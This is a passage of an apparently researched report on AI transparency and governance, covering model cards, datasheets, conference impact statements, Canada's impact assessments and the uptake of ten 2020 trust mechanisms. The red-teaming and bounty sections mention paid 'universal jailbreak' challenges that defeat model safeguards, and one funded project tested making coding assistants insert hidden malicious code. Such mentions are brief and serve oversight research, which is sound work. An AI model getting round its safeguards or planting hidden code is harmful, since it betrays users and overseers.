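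Companies do not publish comparable safety budgets, so the best evidence on safety's actual share of AI research comes from counting papers. Bengio and colleagues cited an estimate that 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concern safety. Counts by Strauss and colleagues imply a higher share, about 12 percent of generative AI papers, but they cover only eleven leading institutions and include work on model reliability that a stricter definition might exclude. More recent figures from the Emerging Technology Observatory, a research project at Georgetown University, imply roughly 56,000 safety articles worldwide from 2019 to 2024. Annual output of these articles grew by 66 percent in the United States and 365 percent in China over that period, but other AI research was growing too, so this does not show whether safety's share rose.

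The public sums are small. Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the area, spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, according to a calculation by Transformer, a news outlet it funds. The largest single programme in Transformer's comparison was Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The announcement of Singapore's S$1 billion plan gives no separate sum for responsible AI, though a third of the plan would be over S$330 million.

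A funder that wanted to meet the target would first have to decide which research counts towards it. AI Singapore's 2025 grant call had four themes: discrimination, copyright, social resilience and the control of agents. Only the last is safety research in the sense of the Singapore Consensus, but all four could count as "safety and ethical use". Depending on the definition, the call could be well below the target or three times the target.

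## Model cards, impact statements and impact assessments, from 2018 onward

In 2018 researchers asked developers to document their models and datasets, computer scientists to discuss the possible harms of their work in their papers, and government agencies to assess automated systems before using them. These requests needed action from far more people than a research agenda does, since a grant-maker can adopt an agenda by adding a few topics to a call for proposals. Each request came as a form or soon became one. Forms take little effort to adopt, and thousands of completed ones are public, so anyone can check what people wrote.

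### One form for data and one for models

Electronic components come with a datasheet that lists their operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, recommended a similar document for datasets used to train and test machine-learning models. Its questions, worded to discourage yes-or-no answers, cover everything from the reasons for creating a dataset to the plans for maintaining it. For example, the creators have to explain how they obtained the data, whether the people in it consented, whether those people could be identified, and which tasks the dataset should not be used for.

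*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), by Mitchell, Wu and colleagues including Timnit Gebru, proposed that a record of one to two pages accompany every released model. The record has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations.

The quantitative analyses are the most demanding part. Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to report results separately by characteristics such as gender, age and skin type, and by combinations of these, because a good average can hide a bad result for one group. Gebru and colleagues cite a study in which three commercial gender classifiers were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men but had error rates as high as 33 percent on darker-skinned women.

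Both papers made allowances for companies. A model card did not require developers to reveal proprietary training techniques, and it could give minimal information about training data when more was impossible. Before any company adopted their questions, Gebru and colleagues tested them on product teams at two large American technology companies and revised them in response. The teams tended to avoid questions about law and ethics when these had their own section, so the researchers removed that section and spread such questions across the others. After feedback from lawyers, they also replaced direct questions about legal compliance with factual ones.

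### From Google to European law

Many of the researchers worked for Google or Microsoft, which were among the first adopters. Gebru and colleagues reported that by January 2020 Microsoft, Google and IBM were piloting datasheets inside product teams, and that Google had released a shorter "data card" with a large collection of images. Google later published software for producing model cards.

Model cards spread much further through Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. A card there is the text on the model's page, with a block of machine-readable details at the top. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) attributes this spread to the researchers' move from Google to Hugging Face. But Hugging Face's code repository already had a folder of model cards in 2020, and Margaret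 Mitchell didn't join until 2021, so the move cannot explain how the practice began there. The link to the 2018 paper is still documented, because Hugging Face's guidance on writing a card cites it.

The companies that train the most capable models now routinely publish a model card or system card for them. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an online index, covers 28 of these cards from nine developers, dated April 2025 to September 2026. The one for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is about 28,000 words long. Mitchell's team had imagined a short document that would let a buyer compare several models, and current cards do not serve that purpose well. According to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), companies use such different sections, metrics and risk categories that comparison is "exceedingly difficult". Most cards also leave out the safeguards around the model, such as access controls and logging.

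Documentation is also becoming a legal duty. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) set out how model and data cards could meet the requirements of the EU's AI Act while the Act was still a draft. Annex IV of the final law requires providers of high-risk AI systems to prepare technical documentation that includes the system's intended purpose, its foreseeable unintended outcomes, and its accuracy for specific groups of people. The last of these is close to the main recommendation of the model card proposal. Where relevant, providers must also include "datasheets" that describe the training data and how it was obtained, selected, labelled and cleaned.

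The shared word is some evidence of influence, but the Act names no paper and engineers had been using the word for decades, so the attribution is probable at most. Mitchell and colleagues wanted people affected by a model to be able to use its card to seek a remedy, whereas providers prepare the Annex IV file for regulators and need not publish it. The Act's duties for high-risk systems had not begun to apply by December 2026.

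The EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose models includes a Model Documentation Form, where companies that sign the code record each model's architecture, size, licence, intended uses, training process, data sources, computing power and energy use. The form specifies which entries are for the EU's AI Office, which are for national authorities and which are for businesses that build on the model. The code encourages signatories to consider making some of this information public.

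### What developers write in the cards

Researchers had cited each of the two 2018 papers more than 2,000 times by 2025, according to *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025). *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined all 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022. About 43 percent of them (32,111) had a model card, and these models accounted for 90.5 percent of downloads. The researchers used keywords to detect which sections each card contained.

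| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly described how they had built the model, which helps other developers reuse it. Far fewer explained where it fails. Cards that reported test results tended to give one figure for the whole test set, without the breakdown by group that was the main point of the original proposal. The share of cards with a training section was rising by 0.2 percent a week, while limitations and evaluation sections were becoming less common.

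Dataset cards, too, can be complete by Hugging Face's template and have almost nothing on the subjects that worried Gebru's team. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) found 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face in March 2023, of which 7,433 had a card with any content. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86.0 percent of cards had all five recommended sections, compared with 7.9 percent of cards for datasets that nobody had downloaded. But even in the top 100, the section on social impact, bias and limitations made up only 2.1 percent of the text.

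Cards have since become more common. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found one for 67 percent of 1.86 million models. Warnings about models' limits still seem scarce. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used an automatic extraction tool on 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each, and the fields for limitations and responsible use in the resulting records were often empty. The tool probably missed some warnings written in ordinary prose, and the sample differs from the 2022 sample, so the result cannot show a trend. However, it gives no sign that most developers now describe their models' limits.

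Cards for the most popular models look better. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download) in January 2026. All but two had a card, and 75.2 percent had safety-related content. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular cards. Both counts rely on keywords, so a vague sentence can score as well as a careful one. Chae and colleagues complain that safety sections often warn that a model "may generate harmful content" without describing any test or observed failure. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports that over 90 percent of 100 Hugging Face cards covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing needs, but only about 60 percent named uses for which the model was unsuitable.

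Popularity matters less than these comparisons suggest. Within the top 500, Chae and colleagues found almost no relationship between a model's downloads and the depth of its safety documentation. The depth depended instead on the developer. Meta and Google wrote a good deal about safety, while Alibaba's Qwen team wrote little. Heavily used models have better cards than obscure ones, perhaps because established organisations make them, but a developer with millions of downloads faces no evident pressure from users to write more.

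### Scores for the largest developers

Hugging Face's figures leave out companies that don't release their models' parameters. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project by researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities, includes these companies as well as those that do. It scores companies on 100 items of information, many of which belong in a model card or a datasheet.

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, when the researchers asked companies to submit reports. Every company in both editions disclosed something new, and companies made information public on an average of 16.6 items. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average then fell to 41. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

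Part of that fall comes from a harder test, because Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new items and made several old ones harder to satisfy. But other evidence suggests that companies also became less transparent. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025, even though it was still one of the three highest scorers. All nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions prepared their own reports in 2024, but in 2025 the researchers prepared Anthropic's and Mistral's. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74 to 30 percent, although the researchers did not contact the same group of companies in both years.

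Companies did tend to publish tests of their models' capabilities and risks. They seldom gave enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, and none adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. Such overlap can make a model look better than it is. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suspect these companies want to avoid a bad score but have little to gain from an excellent one. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice scored slightly higher than other companies, mainly because they disclosed more about how people may use their models.

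### A paragraph on harm in every conference paper

In March 2018 the computer scientist Brent Hecht and other members of the ACM Future of Computing Academy, a group of early-career researchers, published a blog post called *It's Time to Do Something*. They objected that computing papers routinely advertised the benefits of new technology and ignored the harms. They recommended that peer reviewers require researchers to discuss both the positive and negative effects of their work.

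NeurIPS adopted this recommendation two years later, when its 2020 call for papers required a statement on the work's "ethical aspects and future societal consequences", both good and bad. *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement* reproduces the call. NeurIPS's *FAQ* referred researchers to the white paper and blog post by Hecht's group for guidance, so the source of the rule is documented, and unusually clear for one that affected thousands of papers.

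NeurIPS adopted a modified version of the proposal. Researchers with very theoretical work could write that the discussion was not applicable, and a weak statement could not by itself get a paper rejected. This removed much of the pressure that Hecht's group had wanted reviewers to apply. But NeurIPS went further than the group by reserving the right to reject a paper on ethical grounds, whatever its scientific quality. The group had written in its blog post that reviewers should not judge submissions for their impacts, according to a passage quoted in *More than 10k scientific papers were retracted in 2023*, a discussion on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. Technical reviewers could also refer papers to a separate group of ethics experts, according to *AI Ethics Statements*, an analysis of the 2020 statements.

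The analysis concluded that such a requirement needs better incentives, clearer guidance and more open discussion of how it works. Researchers had to predict the social effects of, say, a faster optimisation method, with no established way to do so. They had little reward for doing it well, and naming a serious harm could only make their own paper look worse.

In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory section with a question in a longer checklist, which also covered matters such as reproducibility and the treatment of human subjects. Researchers had to say whether they had discussed potential negative effects, but they could answer no. The 2025 checklist still had a question on broader impacts, and NeurIPS rejected papers without review if they lacked a checklist. The conference therefore still follows a weakened version of the recommendation, which it enforces more strictly than it enforced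 the 2020 section.

ICML, by contrast, made impact statements compulsory in 2024. Its paper template includes a ready-made statement, for work with no unusual implications, that the paper aims to advance machine learning and that none of its many possible consequences needs special mention. A researcher can comply with the rule by pasting this in, without having thought about consequences. That may be reasonable for a paper on pure theory, since an invented harm would inform nobody. But researchers decide for themselves whether their work qualifies, and Hecht's group had started from the observation that researchers overlook the harms of their own work.

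### Canada's assessment of automated decisions

In April 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research centre then based at New York University, published *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, by Dillon Reisman, Jason Schultz, Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker. The report was aimed at governments and covered public agencies that use software to help decide, for instance, who receives a benefit or which neighbourhoods police patrol. Crawford also helped develop datasheets.

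A year later Canada's Treasury Board, which sets management rules for the federal government, issued its *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The directive took effect in April 2019, and departments had a year to comply. It includes a questionnaire with the same name as AI Now's proposal. Officials answer questions about the system, its data and the people it affects, and software converts their answers into a score and an impact level from I to IV. Good safeguards can reduce the score. Higher levels bring stricter duties, and at levels III and IV a human must make the final decision.

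| | AI Now's recommendation | Canada's directive |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The agency assesses effects on fairness, justice and bias | The department completes the questionnaire before the system goes into use |
| Outside review | External researchers can examine the system, including over time | Experts review systems at level II and above; reviewers can come from another government body or a paid contractor |
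| Publication | The agency informs the public before it acquires the system | The department publishes the results of the assessment |
| Public comment | The agency invites comments and answers questions | No general duty |
| Challenge | People can contest a poor assessment or a harmful use | The department tells people how to contest the decision about them |

Canada adopted the parts of AI Now's five points that a department can carry out alone and dropped or narrowed those that would give outsiders a say. A resident who believes that a department has underestimated a system's risks can read the published assessment but has no special procedure for contesting it. The directive also adds useful provisions that the five points lack. The most important is that duties increase with a system's potential impact, so a department doesn't have to treat a simple sorting tool like a system that could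 take away someone's right to stay in the country.

The directive refers to Canadian laws and policies but to no academic work. The shared name and the short interval suggest some influence, but Canadian departments had been doing privacy impact assessments for years, and officials could have extended that idea to algorithms without AI Now's help. Based on the texts alone, the attribution is parallel.

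Compliance is difficult to measure because a department that skips the assessment leaves no public record of doing so. In 2024 the Tracking Automated Government register, a project led by Joanna Redden of Western University in Ontario, listed about 300 automated tools in Canadian government, many times the number of assessments that departments had published. Some of the other tools may not have needed one, because the directive does not cover systems acquired before April 2020 or tools that play no part in decisions about people. The public cannot tell which of the missing assessments were required. AI Now had recommended listing systems for public comment before purchase, which would have made this much easier to determine. The rule has lasted, and in 2023 the government extended it to cover decisions about its own staff.

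### Whether filling in a form changes anything

These forms were meant to lead buyers to choose more suitable models, researchers to reconsider projects, and agencies to fix or abandon biased systems. There is little direct evidence of how often this happens, and counting empty sections does not measure it.

Liang and colleagues wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had a very short card or none, then compared the change in downloads, from the three weeks before to the three weeks after, with that of 92 similar models. Downloads rose moderately for the models with new cards. Users evidently notice documentation, which gives developers a selfish reason to write it. But the experiment didn't measure whether people used the models more suitably, and a card that persuaded people to avoid a model would have counted as a failure. Each card took a Hugging Face employee about 40 minutes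 to write, so lack of time is a poor excuse for a company that has spent months training a model.

Defenders of the forms argue that much of the benefit comes from writing them. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, compared the NeurIPS rule with ethics boards and with the impact statements that some funders require. They acknowledged that the statements were hard to write and that researchers lacked guidance, but thought that writing them could help researchers anticipate harms and strengthen the norm that doing so is part of their job. Norms take longer than one conference season to form, and clumsy first statements may be a necessary step. Gebru and colleagues similarly argue that dataset creators who have to explain in a datasheet how they collected their data may decide to collect it differently, a change that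 readers of the finished datasheet would not see.

This is plausible, but it only works if a person does the writing, which is why Gebru and colleagues warned against automating datasheets. Automation is already common on Hugging Face. Of the 639 environmental sections that Liang and colleagues found, about 85 percent appeared to come from model-building software. Laufer and colleagues found that about 30 percent of models adapted from other models had cards whose wording indicated automatic generation, and that these models' cards were on average half as long as those of the models they came from. Automation may improve the reporting of carbon emissions, since software can measure electricity use more reliably than a developer can remember it. Liang and colleagues welcome it for making developers aware of their models' footprint. Filling in a limitations section from a template has no such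 advantage, because the developer may never have looked for the limitations.

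## Ten mechanisms proposed in 2020 and what became of each

Developers write their own model cards, and readers usually cannot check the contents. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) set out to fix this problem in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. More than 80 AI organisations had published ethics principles by then, but outsiders could seldom tell whether a company was following them. For example, customers could not confirm that a translation service protected confidential documents. Developers also had a reason to cut corners, because they could not tell whether their rivals were as careful as they claimed.

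Brundage and colleagues wanted developers to make "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that outsiders could weigh against evidence. They admitted that this works best for narrow claims. Checking a system's score on one safety test is much easier than checking that the system is safe, which is what the public wants to know. They thought regulation would still be necessary, because people harmed by a false claim may be unable to do anything about it.

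The paper grew out of a workshop in April 2019 and has 59 authors from 30 institutions. Ten worked at OpenAI and five at Google. Others came from universities, think tanks, Intel and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and civil-society groups together. Some authors therefore worked for the companies that would have to act on the recommendations, although most were not committed to all of them.

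### The ten requests

Most of the requests are modest. One, for example, is for developers to "pilot" bounties, and another is for one laboratory to measure the computing power behind one project. The table shows the highest level of uptake by any adopter, even if that adopter used a weaker version of the request or later dropped it.

| Mechanism | Request | What exists | Highest level | Attribution |
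|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party auditing | A coalition should set up a task force on how to conduct and fund audits | Illinois law requires annual audits of large developers from 2028 | Legal duty | Parallel |
| Red-team exercises | Developers should run them and share their methods | Companies test most major models this way; EU law requires it for the most capable ones | Legal duty (EU); regular practice (companies) | Parallel (EU); probable (companies) |
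| Bias and safety bounties | Developers should pilot them | Companies have paid outsiders who get round a model's safeguards | Regular practice | Probable |
| Incident sharing | Developers should share more, including through joint channels | Public databases; laws that require reports to governments | Legal duty | Parallel |
| Audit trails | Standards bodies should develop requirements for safety-critical AI | EU law requires automatic logs in high-risk systems, but the duty does not yet apply | Legal duty | Parallel |
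| Interpretability | Developers and funders should support research into how models work inside | Company research teams and public grants | Regular practice | Parallel |
| Privacy-preserving machine learning | Developers should build, share and use tools with common performance measures | Open-source tools; US guidelines for evaluating one technique | Regular practice | Parallel |
| Secure hardware | Industry and academia should develop security features for AI chips | Nvidia sells AI chips with an isolated mode for sensitive data and models | Regular practice | Parallel |
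| Precise compute measurement | At least one laboratory should measure one project in great detail | EU law requires developers to document the computing power used in training | Legal duty | Parallel |
| Computing for academics | Governments should fund much more of it | National programmes in the United States and Britain | Regular practice | Parallel |

Some version of each of the ten mechanisms has been adopted, five as legal duties and five as regular practice. Excluding the parallel cases leaves only red-teaming and bounties, both of which are regular practice, so there is reason to credit the paper with at most two of the ten adoptions and none of the legal duties.

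Even the 50 percent figure is generous, because every legal duty except red-teaming differs substantially from what Brundage and colleagues requested. They asked for a task force on auditing, not an audit law. Incident reports go to a government agency and may never reach other developers. The logging duty has not begun, and a single total for computing power is much less informative than the detailed account of one project they wanted. By a stricter count, six mechanisms were adopted in roughly the form requested.

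### Red-teaming

A red team attacks its own side's plan or system to find weaknesses before an enemy does. Red teams were routine in computer security by 2020, and a growing number of AI companies had their own, though few had much expertise in attacking machine-learning systems. Brundage and colleagues also wanted red-teamers from different organisations to form a community, publish their methods and study cases together. Smaller companies could then use expertise they could not afford to hire.

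Red-teaming spread quickly after 2022. OpenAI's March 2023 system card for GPT-4 described how more than 50 outside experts had tested early versions for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. That July, seven companies promised the White House that both their own staff and outsiders would red-team their models. Red-teaming is now a standard part of system cards. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to conduct and document adversarial testing.

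Companies have shared some of their red-teaming methods. In 2024, for example, Microsoft released its software for automating such attacks. But a developer normally decides who attacks its model, for how long, and which findings appear in the system card, so readers still have to trust the developer. Brundage and colleagues foresaw this problem and suggested that third-party auditors could check the quality of red-teaming. Companies adopted red-teaming long before they accepted such audits, perhaps because a red team is useful to a developer even if no outsider verifies its work.

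Attribution is probable because OpenAI and Anthropic both employed co-authors of the paper, and their practice matches its request. Brundage stayed at OpenAI until 2024, and Logan Graham went on to lead a red team at Anthropic. The attribution is only weakly probable, though, because companies already had red teams when the paper came out and could well have expanded them anyway as their models became more capable.

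### Bounties for bias and safety

Software companies have long paid "bug bounties" to outsiders who report security flaws. Brundage and colleagues suggested also paying people who report that an AI system treats groups of people unfairly or behaves unsafely. They noted that journalists and civil-society groups had exposed much of the known bias in AI systems, and that users who found a problem often had nowhere to report it except social media. They also listed what a company would have to settle first, such as how much to pay for faults of different severity and when to make them public. A bounty might be worth paying even for a fault that nobody knew how to fix, since users could be warned.

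Twitter ran the first prominent bias bounty in the summer of 2021. It published the code of an algorithm it had used to crop users' photographs and offered a top prize of $3,500 for showing how the algorithm could cause harm. The winner altered pictures of faces and found that the algorithm favoured people who looked young, slim and light-skinned. Brundage and colleagues thank Rumman Chowdhury, who led the Twitter team responsible, for comments on earlier versions of the paper. The paper probably influenced the bounty, given this contact, the similarity between the bounty and the proposal, and the fifteen months between them. The practice did not last at Twitter, which dismissed most of the team in November 2022 after Elon Musk bought the company.

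Companies took longer to adopt safety bounties. The bug bounty OpenAI opened in April 2023 covered ordinary security flaws but excluded problems with what its models wrote. Anthropic, where co-authors Jack Clark and Amanda Askell now work, offered up to $15,000 in August 2024 for a "universal jailbreak", a method that reliably defeats a model's safeguards across many subjects. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a jailbreak that would get its model to answer a set of dangerous questions about biology.

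These programmes are narrower than the original proposal. Brundage and colleagues had also imagined bounties for disproving claims that a system was robust in unfamiliar conditions. A jailbreak is easier to judge, because the model either answers the forbidden questions or doesn't. Bias has no such clear test, and bias bounties have not become routine at the large developers. Outsiders who look for faults without an invitation risk losing their accounts or facing legal action, and later proposals would give them legal protection.

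### Sharing incidents

An AI incident occurs when an AI system behaves in an unexpected or unwanted way and causes, or could have caused, harm. A developer that discloses an incident gets all the bad publicity, while its competitors get most of the benefit. Brundage and colleagues therefore proposed a neutral body that would collect reports under confidentiality agreements and remove the names of the companies involved. It would need a secure database and researchers to look for patterns.

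The Partnership on AI was already building the AI Incident Database when the paper appeared, using volunteers and contractors to gather cases from public sources. The database opened to the public in November 2020, and a separate non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, later took it over. In 2023 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched a monitor that uses software to find incidents in news stories. In 2025 it added a common reporting framework of 29 criteria so that countries could describe incidents in the same way.

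Both databases are useful for finding out which harms have already attracted attention. But they rely on published reports and lack the proposed confidential channel, so they do little about the problem that led to the recommendation, which was that companies know about failures nobody else has seen. A journalist can report that a chatbot gave someone dangerous advice, but is unlikely to learn about a near miss inside a laboratory.

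In June 2026 the US House Science Committee voted 29–0 for a bill to create a public version of such a channel. The AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act would have the federal standards agency, NIST, run a voluntary reporting programme and a national database of AI flaws. It also provides for common definitions, much as the OECD framework does. The committee vote is only an endorsement, and a voluntary programme would leave developers with the same reasons not to report flaws. Some state laws and the EU's AI Act go further and require the largest developers to report serious incidents to the authorities.

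### Computing power for academics

Academics often cannot check a company's claims about a large model because they lack the computers to run or reproduce it. Brundage and colleagues asked governments to pay for more computing power for academics. Academics could then build open alternatives to commercial models, run companies' models on their own machines to look for hidden faults, use AI to test other AI, and check how much computing power a system had really needed. They also warned against relying on donations from companies, because these depend on how well the donors' businesses are doing.

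The American programme is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which NSF launched as a pilot in January 2024 under an executive order by President Biden. It gives researchers and teachers access to computers, data and models. According to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, the pilot had 13 federal agencies and 28 private contributors, and had supported more than 600 research teams. By September 2026, NSF counted more than 800 research projects.

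The pilot was due to end in January 2026, but NSF has begun turning it into a lasting programme, with a new operations centre led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center. The centre will receive $35 million over five years (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). The money is for operations, management and coordination, not for research or infrastructure, according to Grantexec's listing of the grant, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. In August 2026 NSF also announced a $100 million programme of state and regional hubs to widen access to computing.

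Both sums depend on NSF, whose budget is in dispute. The president asked Congress for $4 billion for the agency in fiscal year 2027, 54 percent less than the $8.75 billion enacted for 2026, according to the American Institute of Physics. Congress had rejected a similar request the year before. FABBS's *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026) reported that a House subcommittee proposed $7 billion, which would still be a 20 percent cut.

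Congress has also not passed a law establishing NAIRR permanently. The CREATE AI Act, which would do so, cleared the House Science Committee in September 2024 (Axios, 2024) but did not become law. Senators reintroduced it in April 2026, and in June the House Science Committee approved the House version 29–0. Support is evidently broad, but the programme has so far relied on decisions that a later administration could reverse.

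It is less clear that NAIRR serves the purpose Brundage and colleagues intended. Its goals include "AI interpretability, security and trust", alongside scientific discovery and training workers. Of the five projects NSF highlighted after two years, one tested whether attackers could make AI coding assistants insert hidden malicious code, and another will let academics study the internal computations of large language models. A third measured how well AI systems could untie virtual knots. The other two used AI to identify farm pests and to plan cancer treatment. NSF picked these projects for publicity, so they may not be typical, but they suggest that scrutiny of AI is one use among several.

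The programme also depends on some of the companies that academics might want to scrutinise. Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (2026) lists Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft among the programme's partners. Their contributions may let researchers do work they otherwise couldn't, but the 2020 paper described this kind of support as unreliable in the long run.

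Britain has put more public money into computing hardware. Its AI Research Resource began with £250 million for two supercomputers, Dawn in Cambridge and Isambard-AI in Bristol. The government has since promised over £1 billion more and aims to make the resource twenty times larger by 2030, according to *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026). Academics, industry and the public sector can all use it.

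Neither country's programme has a demonstrated link to the 2020 paper, which cited three earlier publications that had called for more academic computing. In its announcement, NSF described its regional hubs as a response to recommendations in a different report, *Science: A New Golden Age*.

### Why hardware took longer

A developer can assemble a red team in weeks, but adding a security feature to hardware takes longer because it requires a new chip. Brundage and colleagues were interested in secure enclaves, isolated parts of a computer where programs can safely handle sensitive data even if an intruder controls the rest of the machine. In 2020 these existed on general-purpose processors but not on the specialised chips used for the largest AI models.

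On ordinary processors, using an enclave could have little effect on speed and accuracy. In one test that Brundage and colleagues cite, each training pass of a small image-recognition model took 12.9 minutes inside an enclave and 12.3 minutes outside it, and accuracy fell from 92.4 to 90.8 percent. Redesigning specialised chips would be more expensive. A manufacturer would have to pay for the security work again with every new design, and would have fewer chips to spread that cost over if it made them in small batches or soon replaced them. Many makers of AI chips were also much smaller than Intel or Nvidia.

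Nvidia solved part of this problem with its H100 chip, announced in 2022, which has an isolated mode for confidential data and models. Nvidia sells enough chips to spread the design costs, and its customers want their data protected for their own reasons, so a position paper probably didn't persuade the company to add the mode.

Measuring computing power precisely is also difficult because there is no agreed unit of work. A calculation with 64-bit numbers demands far more of a chip than one with 8-bit numbers, but a simple count treats them as the same. When developers build on a model that someone else trained, it is unclear how much of the earlier work to include. Brundage and colleagues wanted a detailed trial before anyone set a standard, and explicitly did not recommend making all developers report in full detail. European law imposed a general duty to document training compute without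 waiting for such a trial.

Congress has since become interested in chip security, mainly to keep American chips out of China. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify the location of advanced AI chips before they could be exported. The Commerce Department would have 180 days after enactment to impose the requirement, according to Legis1, a site that tracks legislation. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026).

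The Chip Security Act would do little for the 2020 proposal. It concerns proof that a chip has stayed in a particular place, whereas one of the guarantees that Brundage and colleagues found most promising was proof that a model had never left a particular chip, which could protect the model from theft. The bill also might not require new hardware. A July 2025 draft published by the House Rules Committee (2025) would have accepted on-site inspections, a company's certification that all its chips were accounted for, or signals exchanged with a trusted server to estimate a chip's location. The signal exchange could run on secure software or firmware.

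In July 2026 supporters planned to add the bill to the Senate's annual defence legislation, according to *Tech* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). Two months earlier, according to a release from the Office of Senator Warner (2026), the Senate had passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward whistleblowers who report smuggling but would not change the chips. The bills have made chip security a current political issue, and a chip that can prove its location might one day help to prove other things. But the bills are designed to catch smugglers, and a developer could comply with all of them without making its claims about its models any easier to check.

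### Whether these practices were coming anyway

One objection to crediting the paper is that it mostly described things that were already happening. "Toward Trustworthy AI Development" itself says that some of the mechanisms existed and needed to be extended. Besides the red teams and the incident database, there were already several open-source projects building privacy tools, which large technology companies were using. The selection of mechanisms adds to the doubt, because it favoured ideas for which the 2019 workshop had found clear next steps, so proposals with good prospects were more likely to make the list.

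The paper may still have helped by putting these ideas in one place. Haydn Belfield, a lead author, said when it came out that almost all developers wanted to act responsibly but that it had been unclear "what they can concretely do", according to CSER, the Cambridge research centre where Belfield worked. If a manager at an AI company read the list and came to see outside scrutiny as a normal part of the job, Weiss would call that conceptual use, which the table's attribution grades mostly don't capture.

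Some commentators at the time also questioned whether the requests were specific enough to follow. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a short response in the newsletter Dynamically Typed, doubted that anyone could write a sensible audit-trail standard for AI as a whole, since a self-driving car and a social media moderation system need very different records. The EU's AI Act requires all high-risk systems to keep logs but leaves much of the detail to technical standards, so the problem now falls to standards bodies, as Brundage and colleagues had proposed.

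Of the ten mechanisms, the objection is weakest for bounties, where the paper is most likely to have made a difference. According to the paper, outsiders in 2020 had "no formal process" for reporting bias and safety problems to developers. Co-author JB Rubinovitz had already explored bias bounties, but companies were not yet acting on the idea. Fifteen months later Chowdhury, who had commented on a draft of the paper, ran one at Twitter. She may well have done so without the paper, since bug bounties were already familiar in the software industry.

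## Government testing bodies and compute thresholds, 2021 to 2026

Brundage and colleagues (2020) wanted outsiders to be able to check what AI companies say about their systems. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) argued that governments should do much of this checking themselves, and should build up the staff, tools and data to measure AI systems continuously. Jess Whittlestone worked at CSER in Cambridge at the time. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had also co-written the 2020 report.

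### What the 2021 proposal asked for

Whittlestone and Clark distinguished measuring a system, which reduces uncertainty about it at one moment, from monitoring it, which repeats the measurement so that officials can see what is changing. Their main example was face recognition. In 2019, NIST tested more than a hundred commercial systems and found large differences in accuracy between demographic groups, but companies update such systems constantly, so an occasional audit soon goes out of date.

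Repeated measurements would also let officials compare trends. For instance, a government could track image-recognition systems' scores on a standard set of photographs and on harder sets of confusing pictures, cartoons and sculptures. If scores rose only on the standard set, the systems would be getting more capable without getting more robust.

Besides testing products, the proposal included counting research papers by topic and country, recording cases of harm, tracking the spread of AI through the economy, and finding out who controlled the necessary computing power. Officials could use the results to check compliance with regulation, publish rankings, choose research to fund and get early warning of risks. Whittlestone and Clark feared that governments would set up a measurement body unconnected to actual decisions, so they recommended starting with small pilot projects that answered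 a question some department already had. They predicted that without better information, new products would take officials by surprise and lead to hurried, imprecise laws.

### The British institute

In March 2023 the UK government announced a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. It appointed the investor Ian Hogarth as chair in June and renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. In November, at an international summit at Bletchley Park, it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The United States announced its own institute during the summit, according to IET's *UK and US launch AI safety institutes*. TIME also lists Singapore and Japan among the countries that copied the British model.

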